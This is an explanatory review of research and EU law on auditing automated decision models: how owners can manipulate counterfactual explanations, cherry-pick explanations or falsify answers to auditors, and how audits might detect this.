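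This is close to the worst case. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) prove in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* that the nearest counterfactuals of two people differ by at most twice the distance between the people plus twice the first person's recourse cost. In the circle, this bound is 2.02.

No way of choosing a single explanation can avoid the problem in general. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no method can always point people towards a change that works and is within their reach while also changing its advice only gradually from one person to the next.

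Their argument is easiest to follow on a line. Suppose the model accepts anyone at −1 or below and anyone at 1 or above, and people can move by up to 1.2. Someone at −0.5 can only succeed by moving left, and someone at 0.5 only by moving right. Anyone between −0.2 and 0.2 can succeed by moving either way. If the advice is a number, negative for left and positive for right, and it changes continuously with position, it must be zero somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2. A person at that point is advised not to move, even though moving far enough in either direction would get them accepted.

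The conflict disappears if the accepted region is convex, meaning a straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it. Linear models satisfy this, but most neural networks do not. Only the exact centre of the circle has no unique nearest point, but Fokkema and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond that point, because everyone near it has a close neighbour who gets very different advice. An auditor therefore cannot treat a sudden change in advice between two similar people as evidence of manipulation.

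Researchers have paid relatively little attention to this kind of instability. A 2024 survey by Jiang and colleagues lists 35 methods for robust counterfactuals, of which 18 deal with changes to the model, such as retraining, and only 5 with changes to the person's data. One of those five comes from the 2021 paper by Slack and colleagues itself.

Artelt and colleagues propose choosing plausible counterfactuals, which resemble real accepted people, instead of the nearest ones, and report evidence that the plausible ones vary less. This is unlikely to stop an attacker on its own, because the prototype method has a similar aim and the attack still more than halved its recourse costs.

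### Reporting several counterfactuals

A more direct remedy is to report several counterfactuals. In the circle, both people could learn about both routes. Leofante and Potyka first consider a method that returns every accepted point whose cost is within some margin of the minimum. They prove that one person's nearest counterfactual then also appears in the list of anyone less than half that margin away. Such a list can be infinitely long, so they propose an approximation:

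1. Collect the training examples that the model accepts and keep the ones closest to the applicant.
2. Go through them in order of distance, and drop any that lie in nearly the same direction as one already chosen.
3. For each remaining example, repeatedly halve the line between it and the applicant to find a point where the model's decision changes.

They compared this with DiCE, which also returns several counterfactuals. The tests used small neural networks and at most five counterfactuals per person. They added a little noise to each person's data, ran both methods again and measured how far the new set of counterfactuals was from the old one. The table gives the stricter of their two measures, which is based on the worst-matched counterfactual in each set and uses Manhattan distance.

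| Data set | Change in advice: Leofante and Potyka | Change in advice: DiCE | Average recourse cost: Leofante and Potyka | Average recourse cost: DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.51 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 1.83 |
| NO2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.26 |
| Online news | 1.94 | 2.59 | 2.70 | 3.59 |

The new method's advice changes about a quarter less than DiCE's, and its recourse requires smaller changes from people. It takes at most 0.3 seconds per person, while DiCE takes one to six minutes. But how much the advice changes varies a lot from person to person. For diabetes, the standard deviation is 0.44 for the new method and 0.25 for DiCE, both larger than the difference between their averages. On the more lenient measure, which averages over the whole set, one DiCE result for NO2 is 0.87. This is probably a misprint, because the average cannot exceed the stricter measure, which is 0.47.

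Leofante and Potyka cite the manipulation attack as a reason for their work, but they tested only ordinary models. Their full list, which contains every accepted point nearly as close to the applicant as the nearest one, would defeat the attack for the same reason an exact search would. Their approximation might not, because it searches only along lines from the applicant to accepted training examples and would miss a small accepted region that none of those lines crosses. Even when a line crosses such a region, the halving can skip over it and stop at a more distant boundary.

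## How far can an explanation supplied by the model's owner be trusted?

In Slack and colleagues' attack, the auditor at least runs the search for counterfactuals itself. A rejected applicant usually can't do that, and has to rely on an explanation from the company that made the decision.

### History: earlier attacks on explanations

Before anyone attacked counterfactuals, researchers had shown how to manipulate other post-hoc explanations, which are computed after a decision and from outside the model. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues studied fairwashing, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. In their version, the owner explains a complex model through a surrogate, a simpler model chosen because it imitates the original well but looks fairer. In 2020 Slack and colleagues attacked LIME and SHAP, two methods that score how much each feature contributed to a decision. LIME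 makes many altered copies of a person's data, records the model's decisions on them and fits a simple linear formula to those decisions. Many of the copies look unlike any real person, so the owner can train a second classifier to recognise them, then apply a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to the copies. Slack and colleagues tested the attack on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, with a model that decided by race alone. The attack shifted the importance from race to an irrelevant feature every time, while the model's decisions about real people stayed the same.

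### What European law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and the company has to supply it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in her case, C-203/22, that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). She can ask for "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The Court of Justice of the EU (2025) added that a national court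 could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The case also raised the question of how to verify that such information is accurate and consistent with the rating, according to the headnote to the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that considers the information a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then balances the interests.

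Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a similar right for people affected by certain high-risk systems. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, which has exceptions listed in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). A 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, but the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A company could still dispute that Article 86 already applies, because Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in the postponed part.

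### Choosing an explanation without attacking anything

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations of this kind cannot do what the law requires of them. They call a context cooperative when everyone wants the most informative explanation, as when a developer debugs a model. In an adversarial context, such as a bank rejecting a borrower who suspects discrimination, the bank wants an explanation the borrower can't use against it.

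The bank can get an explanation that suits it without manipulating any method. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so different methods summarise different aspects of the model, and no mathematical rule makes one of them correct. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the data that some methods use for comparison, and the model itself. Using a common type of model on the German Credit data set, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient boosted tree also worked for logistic regression. On a breast cancer data set, they found many counterfactuals that changed a single variable for linear regression and none for a random forest, although both models had similarly low error.

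A borrower can't expose this kind of selection by testing the explanation, since the advice is true and would work. An outside examiner must be able to query the model even to check that the explanations match it, and with that access can look for discrimination directly. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise examiners to ignore the owner's explanations and design their own tests.

That is good advice for testing approval rates, but it doesn't solve the problem for recourse. Measuring recourse requires searching for counterfactuals, and the manipulation attack works even when the auditor runs the search.

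*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), the most recent survey of the field, goes further. It states that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model treats groups fairly in its reasoning, because observational data cannot settle the question without causal assumptions. Recourse cost is easier to check, since an exact search can measure it without any information about the model's reasoning.

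Bordt and colleagues concede that explanations are useful when interests align, and the best reply to them starts there. A developer looking for errors has no reason to pick a flattering counterfactual. Even a lender and a borrower share some interests, since lenders earn money from applicants who become creditworthy. Where interests conflict, a regulator could prescribe the distance function, the search method and its starting point in advance, which would reduce the hundred possible explanations to one. Bordt and colleagues object that there is no principled way to choose among counterfactuals, but a rule could remove the lender's discretion even if other rules were just as reasonable. The lender would still choose the model, which also affects the explanations.

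### Can an auditor detect cherry-picking?

Hinns and colleagues tested what happens when the owner keeps some of that discretion and cherry-picks by withholding a counterfactual that ranks above the one reported. They call the models, search methods and ranking criterion together the specification. In their example, Bob rejects Alice's loan application and says he prefers explanations that change few features. He tells her she would have been approved with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Changing only her gender to male would also have been enough, so by his criterion he should have told her that instead.

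An auditor sees only the specification the owner states. With full procedural access, the auditor has the code, model, random seeds and ranking criterion, and can rerun everything. With partial access, some of these are missing, often the seeds or the model. With explanation-only access, the auditor has only the explanations, as when rejected applicants compare their letters.

The experiments with full access used a random forest trained on Adult, the census data set. Running DiCE's random search with ten seeds gave ten candidate explanations for each person, and the owner secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the owner claimed to report the nearest counterfactual, an auditor who reran the search for ten people could see that some of the reported ones were not the nearest. The owner then claimed to report the counterfactual that changed the fewest features,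 and all ten explanations were consistent with this. The auditor found exceptions only after checking 100 people, 8 of whom had a better explanation that the owner had passed over. The number of changed features is a small whole number, so candidates often tie for the fewest, and the owner can pick one that leaves sex, relationship and marital status unchanged.

If 8% of cases reveal the selection, an audit of ten people chosen at random misses it about 43% of the time. An auditor would need to check 36 people for a 95% chance of catching it. Both figures assume that the owner committed to the ranking criterion before seeing the candidates. An owner who chooses the criterion afterward can often find a respectable one that ranks their preferred explanation first.

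Partial access makes detection even harder. Hinns and colleagues compared searches with and without the ban on sensitive features in 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. In 25 pairs, the search with the ban produced explanations that changed fewer features, so by this measure an owner who cherry-picked looked better than an honest one. The random seed often affected the results more than the cherry-picking did.

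An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting manipulation unless they know that the model is simple. For example, a lender might claim to use a linear model of income and gender, while its letters imply that men need an income below €50,000 and women need one above it. No linear model can produce both rules, so the claim must be false.

Auditors have a better chance of detecting manipulation when the explanation is a surrogate model. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) shows why the size of the fairness gap alone is not enough to reveal fairwashing. Suppose a surrogate accepts 90% of the people the original model accepts and 10% of those it rejects, in both groups. If the original's acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points, the surrogate's differ by only 16, so even an honest surrogate can make the model look fairer than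 it is. But a fairwashed surrogate has to make different errors for each group, accepting too many people from one and too few from the other. The paper's detector compares the errors between groups. Owners who knew about the detector and tried to evade it could not get the surrogate's gap below 10 percentage points. The detector works because the auditor can compare the surrogate's decisions with the original model's across many people, which a single counterfactual does not allow.

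For counterfactuals, Hinns and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the owner's choices in advance. They want owners to publish every setting and seed, and to state computing budgets in iterations, since a time limit gives different results on different machines. A policy should fix the seeds so that owners cannot pick favorable ones, and sectors such as banking should agree on common methods and ranking criteria. Reproducibility alone is not enough, because an auditor who reproduces an explanation learns that the stated procedure can produce it, but not how many other procedures the owner tried first.

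### Should auditors keep their method secret?

A fixed procedure makes it harder for the owner to cherry-pick explanations, but it also lets the owner train the model against a known counterfactual search. Slack and colleagues nevertheless expect fairness audits to be public, like the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard tests.

How much secrecy would help depends on whether a model trained to mislead one search method also misleads others, which Slack and colleagues did not test. If it doesn't, an auditor could publish several methods and choose one at random after the owner submits the model. The owner might respond by training against all of them at once. This would probably be harder, but Slack and colleagues did not test it either.

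The argument for secrecy is stronger when the owner can give the auditor false answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who has some idea of how an honest model would behave, for example from a set of cases with known correct answers, and who becomes suspicious if the owner's answers don't fit. They prove that an owner who knows exactly what the auditor would consider plausible can always appear both fair and honest, as long as at least one fair model would seem plausible to the auditor. The owner can then answer as that model would. They conclude that auditors should keep the data they use for this check private.

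An auditor can publish the fairness measure and the pass mark while keeping other details of the audit secret. But hiding which people will be checked does little against the recourse attack, because Slack and colleagues measured its success on people they had left out of training. The auditor would have to hide something about the search for counterfactuals. Using random starting points is the obvious way to do this, but it gave mixed results in their experiments.

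### Audits that don't use the owner's explanations

The research on the recourse attack documents no case of a company using it, but companies have interfered with outside scrutiny in simpler ways. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found.

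Godinot and colleagues designed an audit that hides the auditor's queries:

1. The auditor and the owner agree on a long list of cases.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers for a random sample through private information retrieval, a technique that lets someone read entries in a database without revealing which ones.
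4. The auditor compares the two groups' acceptance rates in the sample.

In an ordinary audit the owner knows the sample and can falsify answers where it counts. With 400 cases split evenly between two groups, two false answers are enough to hide a difference of one percentage point. If the owner doesn't know the sample, it has to falsify answers across the whole list. To catch this, the auditor includes canaries, cases for which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from using the company's public service. The chance of catching at least one false answer is

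1 − (1 − q · m/n)^k

where the owner falsifies m of n answers, the auditor has k canaries, and q is the chance that the owner fails to recognise a canary.

On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, the owner falsifies 39 of 1,389 answers in the ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 in the hidden one. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%. On a hate speech data set where the smaller group makes up 8% of cases, the chance rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

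The improvement depends partly on how cautious the owner is. The theorem behind the hidden audit proves that a certain number of false answers is enough to pass with high probability, but not that fewer would fail. In all seven test settings, the number reported for the hidden audit is roughly enough to remove the entire gap between the groups, whereas the owner in the ordinary audit removes only half. An owner who also removed only half in the hidden audit would falsify about 78 answers on COMPAS, face the same 68% chance of detection as in the ordinary audit, and pass about half the time.

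The hidden audit also needs a representative list and canaries that the owner can't easily recognise. It measures demographic parity, the difference in acceptance rates between groups, instead of recourse. An owner whose model accepts both groups at the same rate can answer honestly and pass, however unequal the model's recourse. Godinot and colleagues say that the protocol extends to other measures if one can bound the effect of a single false answer. Recourse would be difficult to add, because a counterfactual search chooses each query based on the previous answer and soon reaches points that are not on the list.

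A company can also pass an audit honestly and then switch to another model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness the new model could add while giving the same answers on every case the auditor checked. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people, the audited model accepts half of each, and the auditor checks 200 people. Even if the auditor chooses them as well as possible, the company can switch to a model whose acceptance rates differ by 80 percentage points. This worst case assumes that the company can train a model to give any pattern of answers, and the ordinary classifiers in their experiments allowed smaller gaps. Checking more people shrinks the possible gap, but only checking every relevant case would eliminate it. The alternative is to prove that the audited model is the one in use. Godinot and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs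 that can verify fairness on the data a deployed model receives, but these require more computation and the owner's active cooperation.
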